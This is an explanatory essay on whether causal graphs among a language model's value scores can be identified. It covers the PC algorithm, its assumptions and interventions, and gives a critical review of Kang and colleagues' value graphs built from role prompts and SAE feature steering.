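# When Can Causal Structure Among a Language Model's Values Be Identified?

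## Causal graphs, value scores and what it means to identify a structure

A value graph is a diagram of how a language model's values depend on one another. Each node stands for a value on which researchers have scored the model, such as achievement, empathy or tradition. An arrow from achievement to empathy means that a change in achievement produces a change in empathy. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew such graphs for two small open models from the models' answers to a questionnaire. Anyone who wants to adjust one value in a model could use such a graph to predict which others will change with it.

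Seeing two value scores change together is not enough to establish a causal arrow between the values. Suppose an engineer pushes a model towards achievement, and on the next round of questions its achievement score has risen and its empathy score has fallen. Achievement may have acted on empathy, so that a model leaning towards success gives less weight to other people's feelings, or the push may have changed both values directly. Both explanations fit the scores, but another experiment could distinguish them. If achievement acts on empathy, raising achievement some other way should lower empathy too. If the push changed both values directly, a more precise push would raise achievement without changing empathy.

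### How a value score is made

*ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws 453 value dimensions, each a named value on which a model is scored, from 44 psychological questionnaires designed for people. The questionnaires ask people how much they agree with first-person statements such as "I dislike unpredictable situations". Chatbots tend to deflect such statements by replying that an AI has no traits of its own, so *ValueBench* uses GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each one as a request for advice, such as "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" The model under test answers in at most 50 words. GPT-4 Turbo then reads the question and answer and rates how far the answer leans towards yes, from 0 to 10. If agreeing with the original statement indicates less of the value, the rating is subtracted from 10. The model's value score is the average rating over all the questions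 for that value.

Two of the questions for achievement are "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" and "Should I hang around doing nothing?" If a model's answers received hypothetical ratings of 8 and 3, the second would be reversed to 7 because idleness conflicts with achievement, and the score on these two questions would be the average of 8 and 7, which is 7.5. Kang and colleagues used the same benchmark but coded the answers differently. They sorted each answer into yes, no or unsure, gave it +1, −1 or 0 according to whether it favoured the value, and averaged the results.

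A value score summarizes the text a model produces and does not directly measure anything inside the model. Some of the variation in scores comes from the judge. When Ren and colleagues showed human annotators pairs of answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rated differently, the annotators agreed with it about which answer leaned further towards yes in 80% of cases. Some variation also comes from the format, since the same model can rate a statement one way and give advice that points the other way.

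Estimating correlations between values requires scores that vary. Ren and colleagues ran each of their six models at the setting that removes random word choice, so each model has exactly one score per value, and six scores per value are too few for serious statistics. Researchers commonly make the scores vary with role prompts, which assign the model a character (name, job, personality type) before it answers. A hundred role prompts yield a table with a hundred rows and one column per value. Each row is the same model under a different description, whereas each row in a psychologist's table would be a different person.

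### Schwartz's circle

Research on human values already has a well-supported account of which values go together and which conflict. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses. Achievement is personal success by social standards, and benevolence is care for the people one deals with often. He arranges the ten in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values conflict. Achievement sits beside power and across from benevolence and universalism, because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022) places the conflict within single acts, since people can and do pursue competing values at different times and in different settings. Samples from 67 nations support the arrangement. The number of values is less settled. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory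 of Basic Individual Values*, treat the circle as a continuum and divide it into 19 values. Neither list includes empathy, and the closest value to it is benevolence.

Schwartz's circle has no arrows, and the distance between two values is the same in either direction. The theory therefore predicts that achievement will tend to be higher when benevolence is lower, but not whether either affects the other. Where Schwartz does use causal language, he describes influence in both directions, expecting the pursuit of success and the pursuit of status to strengthen each other. A negative correlation between achievement and empathy in a language model would therefore be consistent with the circle but would not answer the engineer's question.

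### What an arrow claims, and what the method assumes

A graph makes causal claims by predicting the results of experiments. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, state the prediction for a single arrow. If an arrow runs from achievement to empathy and an experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed, the two will vary together when the experimenter forces achievement to vary, but not when the experimenter forces empathy to vary.

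Most methods for learning graphs from data search for a directed acyclic graph, in which no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. Acyclicity is the assumption that the true structure has this form. It rules out feedback loops, such as achievement raising power and power raising achievement.

The Markov condition links the graph to the data. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are all the variables downstream of it. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. If tradition affects security only through conformity, then among roles with the same conformity score, the tradition score gives no further information about security.

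Under the Markov condition, missing arrows in the graph imply independences in the data. Inferring missing arrows from independences requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so, and never because effects happen to cancel. In a hypothetical example of cancelling, achievement lowers empathy by 0.3 directly but also raises understanding by 0.6, and each unit of understanding raises empathy by 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which cancels the direct effect, so achievement and empathy look unrelated even though achievement affects empathy through both routes.

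Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the graph includes every common cause of any two measured variables. A role prompt that describes a hospice nurse might both raise empathy and lower achievement. If the graph contains only values, the prompt is an omitted common cause. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, warn that this assumption may be hard for psychologists to satisfy, because they can seldom account for every possible confounder. They add that ordinary regression also requires the assumption when researchers interpret the results causally.

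### Chain, fork and collider

Three values are enough to show how much correlations can reveal about causal structure. If power is directly connected to both achievement and empathy, but those two are not directly connected to each other, the arrows can run in four ways.

In a chain, achievement acts on power and power acts on empathy, or the effects run in the opposite direction, from empathy through power to achievement. In a fork, power acts on both achievement and empathy. In all of these arrangements, achievement and empathy are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same power score. In a collider, achievement and empathy both act on power. They are independent overall but become correlated among cases with the same power score. If achievement raises power and empathy lowers it, for example, then a role with high achievement but only middling power must have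 something else lowering its power, and high empathy is a likely cause.

The table gives a worked example with invented numbers. All scores have a standard deviation of 1 and all effects are linear. Power correlates at 0.6 with achievement and at −0.5 with empathy throughout.

| Structure | Correlation of achievement and empathy | The same, with power held constant | Change in empathy if an experimenter raises achievement by 1 | Change in empathy if an experimenter raises power by 1 |
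|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: achievement → power → empathy | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Reversed chain: empathy → power → achievement | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fork: achievement ← power → empathy | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Collider: achievement → power ← empathy | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The collider stands apart in the two correlation columns. The other structures agree there exactly, and more data would not separate them. The reason is a line of algebra. Write A for achievement, W for power and E for empathy. The chain builds the joint distribution of the three scores as

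P(A) · P(W | A) · P(E | W).

But P(A) · P(W | A) is just the joint probability of A and W, which equals P(W) · P(A | W). Substituting gives

P(W) · P(A | W) · P(E | W),

and that is the formula for the fork. Replacing P(W) · P(E | W) by P(E) · P(W | E) gives the reversed chain. Any pattern of scores that one of these graphs can generate, the others can generate as well. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling (2016)* treats the same trio as a single equivalence class, meaning a set of graphs that the available data cannot tell apart, and draws it with plain lines: achievement – power – empathy.

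Raising achievement lowers empathy by 0.30 under the chain but has no effect on it under the fork or the reversed chain. The engineer cannot tell from the correlations which will happen, because they are the same in all three cases.

### The PC algorithm

Kang and colleagues built their value graphs with the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm first removes lines, then adds arrowheads to those that remain. A four-value version of the example in Glymour and colleagues shows the whole procedure. Suppose achievement and empathy each affect power, and power affects social cynicism.

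1. The algorithm starts by joining every pair of values with a plain line, six lines in all.
2. It tests each pair for independence. Achievement and empathy are independent, so their line goes.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again, holding one neighbouring value constant. With power constant, achievement is independent of social cynicism, and so is empathy. Two more lines go. The algorithm would continue with two values held constant, then three, but here no further line disappears. What remains joins power to each of the other values.
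4. It looks for colliders. Achievement and empathy both touch power but not each other, and their line disappeared without power being held constant. In a chain or a fork that could not have happened, so both arrows must point into power.
5. It orients what it can of the rest. The line between power and social cynicism must point away from power, because an arrow into power would create a further collider, with achievement and social cynicism as its causes, and step 4 would have found it.

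Every line now has a direction, and only the true graph remains. The same steps give no line a direction on data from the three-value chain. The algorithm removes the line between achievement and empathy only when it holds power constant, so power is not a collider, and no rule applies to the two remaining lines. The output is achievement – power – empathy. In general, the algorithm draws an arrow where all graphs in the equivalence class agree on the direction and a plain line where they differ.

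Glymour and colleagues report a proof that the algorithm converges on the true equivalence class as the sample grows, provided the independence tests themselves become correct. The proof assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency and independent samples from an acyclic graph. They also report that in general there are no error probabilities for a sample of a given size and no confidence intervals for the graph. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* explains that the algorithm usually deletes a line whenever a test fails to reject independence. Weak evidence of a connection is therefore treated as evidence of no connection, so a small or noisy sample will tend to produce a graph with too few lines. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the algorithm described in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning (2012)* records which values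 it held constant when it deleted each line and uses that record to find the colliders.

### Interventions, steering and SAE features

The last two columns of the table show how interventions can distinguish graphs in the same equivalence class. An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the other causal mechanisms as they were. In the graph, setting achievement removes the arrows into achievement and keeps the arrows out of it. If the fork is true, power normally affects both achievement and empathy. Once the experimenter fixes achievement, it no longer responds to power, and empathy does not change. Raising achievement therefore separates the chain from the fork, and raising power separates the fork from the reversed chain. There are theorems on how many such experiments a larger graph needs.

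Experimenters cannot set a value score directly, though. The score exists only after the model has answered and the judge has rated the answers, so overwriting it would not change the model. Experimenters have to intervene earlier by changing the prompt, retraining the model, or editing its activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next.

Activation steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. In the simplest version, the experimenter adds a steering vector, a fixed direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens some trait. If h stands for the activations at a layer, v for the vector and α for the chosen strength, the model continues its computation from h + αv. Another version uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to represent activations as a few active features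 from a large set and to rebuild the activations from those features. Many SAE features respond to a recognisable topic, and the experimenter can turn one up or down before the SAE rebuilds the activations.

Either technique may count as an intervention on one variable but not on another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that research on the inner workings of language models should state its claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. They reserve the notation do(v = v′) for an edit that fixes its target at a given value, such as overwriting a layer's activations, and use a broader form for steering, scaling and fine-tuning, which alter the target without fixing it. Under either definition, steering intervenes on activations. Calling it an intervention on achievement also requires assuming that any effect of the edit on empathy passes entirely through achievement,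 which is the point in dispute in the engineer's case. Joshi and colleagues add that the measured effect may also reflect the procedure, such as where in the network the edit enters and how strong it is.

### Estimands and the three levels of causal question

Much confusion in this area arises because people use the same words to answer different questions. Joshi and colleagues therefore begin with the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. The question "How are achievement and empathy related?" has at least three possible estimands, one for each level of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the causal ladder.

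The lowest level is association, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be read off that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. For values, the counterpart is the correlation between achievement and empathy across role prompts.

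The next kind of question is about intervention, such as whether the rate of refusal changes when an experimenter overwrites the activations. If it does, then intervening at that place changes refusal under the conditions tested, though intervening elsewhere might work as well, and the effect might not hold for new kinds of prompt. For values, the question is how the average empathy score changes when someone raises achievement.

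The highest level concerns counterfactuals, which are about a single case. For example, we might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying. We might also ask whether a particular answer that scored low on empathy would have scored higher if achievement had been lower. Running the same prompt with and without an edit shows what the edit did to that answer. But the question about achievement also requires deciding what stays the same while achievement changes, and that decision has to come from a model of the causal structure.

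Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The pattern is familiar, but the exact share deserves little weight, because it depends on how one maps verbs like "encodes" or "mediates" onto the ladder, and the study counts only potential mismatches. Steering is one of their examples. A steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a "control handle" for politeness. Showing that the model contains a politeness variable on which its own computation relies requires separate evidence, because the vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well.

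Even a question asked at the right level may have several answers that fit the evidence. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every member of the class and different values for different classes. In the worked example, the chain, the reversed chain and the fork form one class under correlational data. All three connect power with empathy directly, so that connection is identifiable. The effect of achievement on empathy is not identifiable, because it is −0.30 in the chain and 0 in the other two.

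The class depends on which experiments the investigator can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. A new kind of experiment can split a class in the same way, but only if it separately varies things that always changed together in earlier data. Joshi and colleagues also describe texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on these texts can recover a mixture of the two, but neither one separately. The same problem arises for achievement and empathy if every role prompt and steering vector that raises one also directly lowers the other. More edits of that kind would let the engineer measure the joint shift more precisely, but not determine whether achievement had acted on empathy.

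## The case for reading a value graph from a model's answers

Kang and colleagues think a model's own answers can solve much of the engineer's problem. They believe that a causal graph underlies a language model's values, and that the PC algorithm can recover it if the model answers the same questionnaire in enough different roles. They then test whether the graph predicts which values will change in roles and questions not used to build it. This test is the strongest part of their case. Correlations cannot distinguish the chain from the fork, but a graph that reliably predicted side effects would be useful to the engineer even if people disagreed about its arrows.

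### Role prompts as survey respondents

Kang and colleagues chose role prompts because they serve as a counterpart to the wide range of people in a survey, and because a fixed template with a few changing fields makes the roles comparable. Each role has a name, a gender, a job and a four-letter Myers-Briggs personality type. One is Molly Lopez, a female energy manager of type ESTP.

The analogy has some independent support. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models, 300 times under each of five kinds of prompt. They compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Under plain instructions, the repeated runs did not resemble a human population. They came closer when the prompt supplied a name or a description of a person, and closest when it told the model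 to answer as someone who holds a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. Under that last prompt, both the ranking of the values and the correlations between them resembled the human ones, and the correlations followed Schwartz's circle. The prompt gives the model only one value and the model must supply the others, so the match shows that answers within a role are coherent. It does not show why, since the model may simply have learned what people who hold the given value tend to be like.

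Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 newer models on the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and three workplace questionnaires. Changing only the job role in a profile moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the 0.46 that separates the corresponding groups of people. But each simulated employee answered too consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.79 across one person's answers, against 1.19 for a real person. The models also produced significant indirect effects, in which one trait appears to act on another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data show none. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, similarly found that personas built from people's survey histories brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one but failed to recover how answers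 to different questions are related across respondents.

These failures matter less for Kang and colleagues than they would for a pollster, who wants to learn about people. A value graph is supposed to describe the model, so a link that appears in no human sample could still be a real feature of the model. But the failures do suggest that a survey of roles partly measures the model's stereotypes.

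### Building the graphs

Kang and colleagues studied two models tuned to follow instructions: Google's Gemma-2B-IT, with 2 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama3-8B-IT, with 8 billion. They used the 17 value dimensions in *ValueBench* that had more than 20 questions: achievement, empathy, understanding, resilience, positive coping, anxiety disorder, uncertainty avoidance, breadth of interest, organization, social complexity, social cynicism, aesthetic, economic, political, religious, social and theoretical. Some of these are closer to personality traits or beliefs about society than to values in the everyday sense.

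There is some reason to think that such scores measure something stable. Ren and colleagues found that two questionnaires with different items for the same five traits gave very similar profiles. All six of their models also scored low on discomfort with ambiguity in one questionnaire and on uncertainty avoidance in another.

The prompt tells the model to answer according to its values, describes the role, and gives two sample answers to "Should I always be nice to others?", one arguing for yes and one for no. The model writes a short thought about the new question and then answers yes or no. Kang and colleagues average the resulting +1, 0 and −1 codes into value scores.

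The study used 125 roles, 100 for building the graphs (the training roles) and 25 for testing them. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Causal Graph Guided Steering of LLM Values via Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote the roles. For each value, 70% of the questions went to the training roles and 30% to the test roles. Each time a training role answered, it received a random 40% of the training questions, so that no single question could influence every row of the data. For a value with 21 questions, each training score is therefore based on about six.

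Besides roles, the other source of variation was a set of edits to the model's activations. Kang and colleagues took existing sparse autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma and layer 25 of Llama and picked out the 25 most significant features on the words "your values" in the prompt. They reasoned that features active on that phrase are more likely to affect particular values. They then multiplied one feature at a time by 100 at those words. For example, unedited Gemma advised against hanging around doing nothing and in favour of continuing until everything is perfect. Multiplying feature 1312 made the model reverse both answers, which lowered its achievement score.

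The 100 training roles and one empty role, each combined with 25 features, gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 rows of 17 value scores. Every row comes from a model with edited activations, and the edits account for part of the variation, so the label "answers" is slightly inaccurate. However, the PC algorithm received only the scores, without the role or feature that produced each row, and treated the whole table as passively observed data.

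To decide whether two values are independent, the algorithm used Fisher's Z test at the 0.05 level. The test takes the correlation r between two values, with k other values held constant, and computes

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The test rejects independence when |z| · √(n − k − 3) exceeds 1.96, where n is the number of rows. With 2,525 rows and nothing held constant (k = 0), any correlation stronger than about 0.04 in either direction keeps a line in the graph. That sensitivity would be useful to a psychologist, but the calculation assumes independent rows, and these rows share roles and features.

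The procedure gave one graph per model. To make the graphs readable, Kang and colleagues removed every arrow that a longer path already implied. For example, if achievement leads to power and power leads to empathy, the drawing omits a direct arrow from achievement to empathy, but empathy is still downstream of achievement. They describe the results in terms of directed paths and do not discuss how they handled any lines the algorithm left undirected.

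### Testing a graph on new roles and questions

When achievement changes, the values downstream of it in the graph should change too, and the rest should stay as they were. Kang and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. Let s_r(v) be the model's score on value v in role r, let r₀ be a baseline role, and let R(v) be the set of roles in which the score on v differs from the baseline. For any other value v′, they compute how often v′ changes when v does:

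c(v′, v) = (1 / |R(v)|) · Σ 1[s_r(v′) ≠ s_r₀(v′)], summed over the roles r in R(v).

The bracket counts 1 if the score on v′ differs from the baseline and 0 if it does not. For SAE steering the formula is the same, except that the sum runs over the features that change v in the baseline role. Now let S(v) be the values downstream of v in the graph and N(v) the values that are not. The two measures are

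expected changes = (1 / |S(v)|) · Σ c(v′, v), summed over v′ in S(v),

unexpected changes = (1 / |N(v)|) · Σ c(v′, v), summed over v′ in N(v).

A good graph has a high first number and a low second one.

For comparison, Kang and colleagues needed a graph that represents ordinary human understanding of values. They gave GPT-4o the names of the 17 values and asked it to list which values influence which, using Schwartz's theory and common sense. The prompt included sample arrows, such as from understanding to empathy and from resilience to positive coping. The results for the test roles and questions were as follows.

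| Model and method | Expected changes, learned graph | Expected changes, GPT-4o graph | Unexpected changes, learned graph | Unexpected changes, GPT-4o graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama, SAE features | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The learned graphs did better in all eight comparisons. Their advantage on expected changes is large, between 0.12 and 0.25, and their worst result there (0.57) is higher than the GPT-4o graph's best (0.51). The advantage on unexpected changes is much smaller. Three of the four differences are 0.04 or less, and each frequency is based on at most 25 roles or 25 features. The earlier version of the paper, which describes using 10 values instead of 17, reports the same overall pattern.

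Subtracting unexpected from expected changes gives a better idea of what the graphs achieved. For a graph with randomly placed arrows, the difference should be about zero. For the learned graphs it is positive in every case, at 0.13, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.28 in the order of the table. For the GPT-4o graph it is always negative, which means that the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the rest, so beating that graph was not hard. The learned graphs' positive differences are more impressive, because they show that something in those graphs carried over to new roles and new questions. The SAE rows are a slightly easier test, since the paper describes no SAE features beyond the 25 that also went into the training data.

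The direction of the arrows may not be what carried over. In an invented example, suppose that achievement changes in 20 of the 25 test roles, empathy changes in 15, and both change in 12. Then c(empathy, achievement) is 12/20 = 0.60, and c(achievement, empathy) is 12/15 = 0.80. The measure is higher for an arrow from empathy to achievement, but only because achievement changes more often. A graph whose arrows all pointed at the most changeable values could score well without containing any causal information, and the paper does not compare its graphs with such a graph. The measure also ignores whether a score rose or fell, so a prediction that empathy will change counts as fully correct even if the engineer expected it to rise and it fell.

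Kang and colleagues tried other reference graphs. Gemma and Llama each generated one from the prompt given to GPT-4o, and neither model's graph predicted that model's side effects better than the learned graph did. Another graph used the hierarchy in *ValueBench* and treated values under the same broader heading as causally related. It had so few links that its results were unstable, and in some role-prompt tests the learned graph did not beat it. The last graph was based on answers from 47 people to 136 questions, one for each pair of the 17 values, about whether one value directly causes the other. Its results again resembled those for GPT-4o's graph.

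From these comparisons, Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values have a different structure from human values. Their evidence is indirect. Schwartz's circle has no arrows, so GPT-4o had to supply the directions, and only one of the 17 names, achievement, is also among Schwartz's ten values. The 47 participants gave opinions about what causes what, but nobody measured their own values. A closer comparison would put the same questions to a large group of people and run the same algorithm on their answers. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the human-like correlations that Rozen and colleagues found, but both results can be true, because different causal graphs can produce the same correlations and the studies used different models and questionnaires.

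### Why the predictions missed

Even the learned graphs made many wrong predictions. Roughly half of the values they predicted would stay the same changed anyway. Kang and colleagues explain that a role prompt or an SAE feature can directly affect values other than the intended one, which then have effects of their own. Between a quarter and two fifths of the predicted changes did not appear. The researchers suggest that other affected values pushed the opposite way, or that the effect faded over several steps until the questionnaire could no longer detect it.

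Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the graph harder to refute. A defender of the graph can always attribute an unexpected change to a direct effect of the edit, and a missing change to cancellation or fading. The explanations also raise problems for the method. If an edit directly affects several values, it is a common cause of them, and if influences often cancel, faithfulness is in doubt.

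An average role prompt changed 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while an average SAE feature changed 4.3 and 4.2. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that SAE steering is more precise, and add that it caused unexpected changes less often (0.51 against 0.56 in Gemma, 0.46 against 0.47 in Llama). But a role prompt sets a new name, gender, job and personality type together, so it would be expected to change more values than steering one feature at two words of the prompt. The lower count could also mean that the SAE edits were weaker, and the paper does not compare the techniques at equal strength.

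The Gemma count is also hard to reconcile with the table. If an average role changes 14.6 of 17 values, or 86%, then among the roles that change achievement, most other values should change about that often, but the frequencies in the table are 0.69 and 0.56. The count and the frequencies presumably come from different data or use different definitions of a change, but the paper does not explain the difference.

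Further checks suggest that the SAE edits did more than scramble the answers. For each feature and value, Kang and colleagues recorded the share of roles in which the feature raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged, and compared these shares between training and test data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical proportions, the averages for individual features ran from 0.75 to 0.94 in Gemma and from 0.79 to 0.99 in Llama. Some pairs of feature and value scored much lower. Feature 1312, which clearly lowered achievement in the example, scored only 0.10 on social cynicism. Steering also left the model's thoughts and answers about as consistent as before. They were inconsistent in 18% of Gemma's responses without steering and 20% with it, and in 15% of Llama's either way. Within a single value, about one in five of the answers that changed moved in the wrong direction.

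A prompt that defined a value and instructed the model to hold or reject it worked better than the best SAE feature for lowering values in Gemma and for raising them in Llama. SAE features worked better for raising values in Gemma and lowering them in Llama. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend role prompts when steering through the graph does not work as expected.

They state modest limitations. *ValueBench* tests every value in much the same way and has few questions for each, which kept them from including more values and may have hidden some causal relationships. They also recommend repeating the work on larger models. They do not discuss whether the roles or the SAE features might be common causes of the scores.

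### Later work on newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these graphs, a rerun on newer models or a detailed critique. Both models date from the first half of 2024 and are small by current standards, so it is unknown whether the same method would give stable graphs on current models.

*Steering Geometry* (2026), by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, is the closest follow-up. They describe Kang and colleagues' work as the nearest to their own but do not rerun it. They built steering vectors for 20 values in the Schwartz tradition and tested whether vectors for neighbouring values on the circle point in similar directions. With the best method, the rank correlation between the vectors' similarity and the values' predicted closeness on the circle was 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned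 version. They also steered towards each value and measured the effect on each of the others, giving 380 ordered pairs. Methods whose vectors matched the circle better also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

These results support the idea that steering one value has predictable side effects, and in newer models than Gemma-2B-IT. They weaken another part of the case, because the successful predictions came from a theory of human values, the kind of guide that did badly in Kang and colleagues' tests. Some of the disagreement may arise because both of Kang and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned, and some because most of the 17 values have no place on Schwartz's circle. In any case, the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't determine the direction of an arrow in the graph.

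Two other papers draw graphs of values that are easy to confuse with a learned causal graph. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a causal model in which values shape a response, and labels pairs of values as congruent, opposite or irrelevant. Its method rewrites responses to fit a chosen set of priorities. In the graphs in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an arrow means that the model puts one value before another in a given context. The arrows can reverse when the context changes, and they can form a loop. Neither paper tests whether changing one value score changes another.

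### The four claims

Kang and colleagues make four claims that need separate evidence. For example, a graph could predict side effects just by recording which values tend to change together, and SAE features could be more precise than role prompts even if no causal graph existed.

1. A latent causal graph underlies the value dimensions of a language model.
2. Despite alignment training, the structure of this graph differs significantly from that of human values.
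3. The graph predicts the side effects of steering a value, and engineers can use it to reduce the unexpected ones.
4. Steering with SAE features is more precise than steering with role prompts, because it directly affects fewer values.

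## The case that value scores are not causes of one another

The first of these claims is the easiest to doubt. Kang and colleagues infer a latent causal graph from the way 17 value scores vary together, but a sceptic could accept all their numbers and still deny that achievement affects empathy. A score summarises answers, and a summary need not correspond to anything that can have effects. A country's average height and average weight may rise together over a century because of changes in people's bodies and diets, without either average raising the other. The sceptic would say that a causal arrow between two value scores makes no more sense than one between those averages, unless each score measures some internal state of the model.

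### One question per run

Kang and colleagues ask the model one question per run. Each run starts with the same opening text and contains no record of earlier answers, so the model's answer to "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" cannot influence its answer to a question about empathy in another run.

If someone reversed every answer about achievement in the transcripts before computing the scores, the achievement score would change sign and the other 16 would stay the same. The same holds for each of the 17 values, so the correct causal graph of the scores themselves has no arrows.

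The scores still correlate because the runs share the model's weights, the role description and the edit to the activations at the words "your values". Gemma and Llama process text from left to right, so the activations at a given word depend only on that word and the words before it. Since the question comes last, the activations over the shared opening are the same in the achievement run and the empathy run.

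That leaves two places for a causal arrow. While processing the role, the model might compute a leaning towards achievement and derive from it a leaning towards empathy, and both would then be available in every later run. Or a representation of achievement might enter the calculation while the model is answering a question about empathy. One of Kang and colleagues' examples suggests that a consideration tied to one value can affect an answer about another in this way. When they steered Gemma with feature 1312, its thought about perfectionism changed from the importance of personal growth to "unrealistic expectations and disappointment", which has as much to do with coping as with achievement.

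In both cases the arrow connects internal states, which the scores measure indirectly. To establish the arrow, someone has to find those states and show that one acts on the other. Kang and colleagues recorded which scores each SAE feature changed, but they did not identify any feature as the model's achievement or empathy.

The argument would be weaker if the model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, as a person does, because earlier answers could then affect later ones. Even then, the effect may be small. *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) cites a test by Miotto and colleagues, who found that letting a GPT model see its previous answers made no significant difference to its aggregate scores on a values questionnaire. This is weak evidence about links between values, because aggregate scores can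 stay the same while the correlations between them change.

### When two scales ask nearly the same thing

Two scores can also be linked by definition. A thermometer marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit gives two readings that always rise together, but the Celsius reading does not cause the Fahrenheit one. Several of the 17 values come close to this. *ValueBench* defines understanding as the ability to see why people behave as they do and to forgive them when they do wrong, which could also describe empathy. Resilience and positive coping overlap similarly.

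Ren and colleagues knew that the values they study are not separate. They count two values as relevant to each other if one is a subscale of the other, or if they are synonyms or opposites. In one of their source questionnaires, authority is a subscale of power, so raising a model's authority score would raise its power score by arithmetic.

A few shared questions can be enough for the PC algorithm to connect two values. Suppose two scales have 20 questions each, and five questions on one are paraphrases of five on the other, so the model always answers each pair alike. Suppose also that the answers to all other questions are unrelated, and that every question has the same average answer and the same spread. The correlation between the two scores is then the shared fraction, 5/20 = 0.25. If each row of the data uses a random 40% of the questions on each scale, as in Kang and colleagues' study,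 the correlation falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Their independence test keeps a line when the correlation is above about 0.04, so the PC algorithm would connect the two values, and holding other values constant would not remove the line. Depending on the rest of the graph, the algorithm might even give the line an arrowhead.

The engineer's proposed experiment also fails when there is overlap of this kind. A more precise push can separate achievement from empathy only if the two are distinct. An edit that changed the model's answers to one set of questions but not its answers to their paraphrases would make the model inconsistent.

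Research on human questionnaires suggests that the correlations between answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) reviews studies that predict the correlation between two questions from the similarity of their meanings, without using anyone's answers. In three samples of organisational surveys, Arnulf and colleagues found that similarity of meaning explained between 47% and 79% of the variance in the correlations. Hommel and Arslan trained a language model to predict the correlations, and its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. The second figure is more relevant to a value graph, because the graph's nodes are whole scales.

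Such findings have two possible explanations. People who score high on one trait may really tend to score high on the other, and the language may have developed to reflect this. Or, as *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns, similar questions may draw similar answers even when the underlying traits do not overlap.

The same problem affects Schwartz's circle. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) converted each of the 57 statements in a Schwartz questionnaire into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Raw embeddings almost never show two statements as opposed, because all the statements share the general features of ordinary sentences. They therefore subtracted the average embedding of the whole questionnaire from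 each one. The remaining similarities explained 55% of the variance in the corresponding similarities from human data, and a map of the values resembled the one from pooled answers in 49 countries.

That analysis used no respondents, human or machine. If a language model's answers follow the circle, as they did for the models Rozen and colleagues tested, the pattern may therefore reflect what the model has learned about the meanings of the words. The point extends beyond values. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses word embeddings to predict how strongly each questionnaire item tracks the main component of models' scores across questionnaires.

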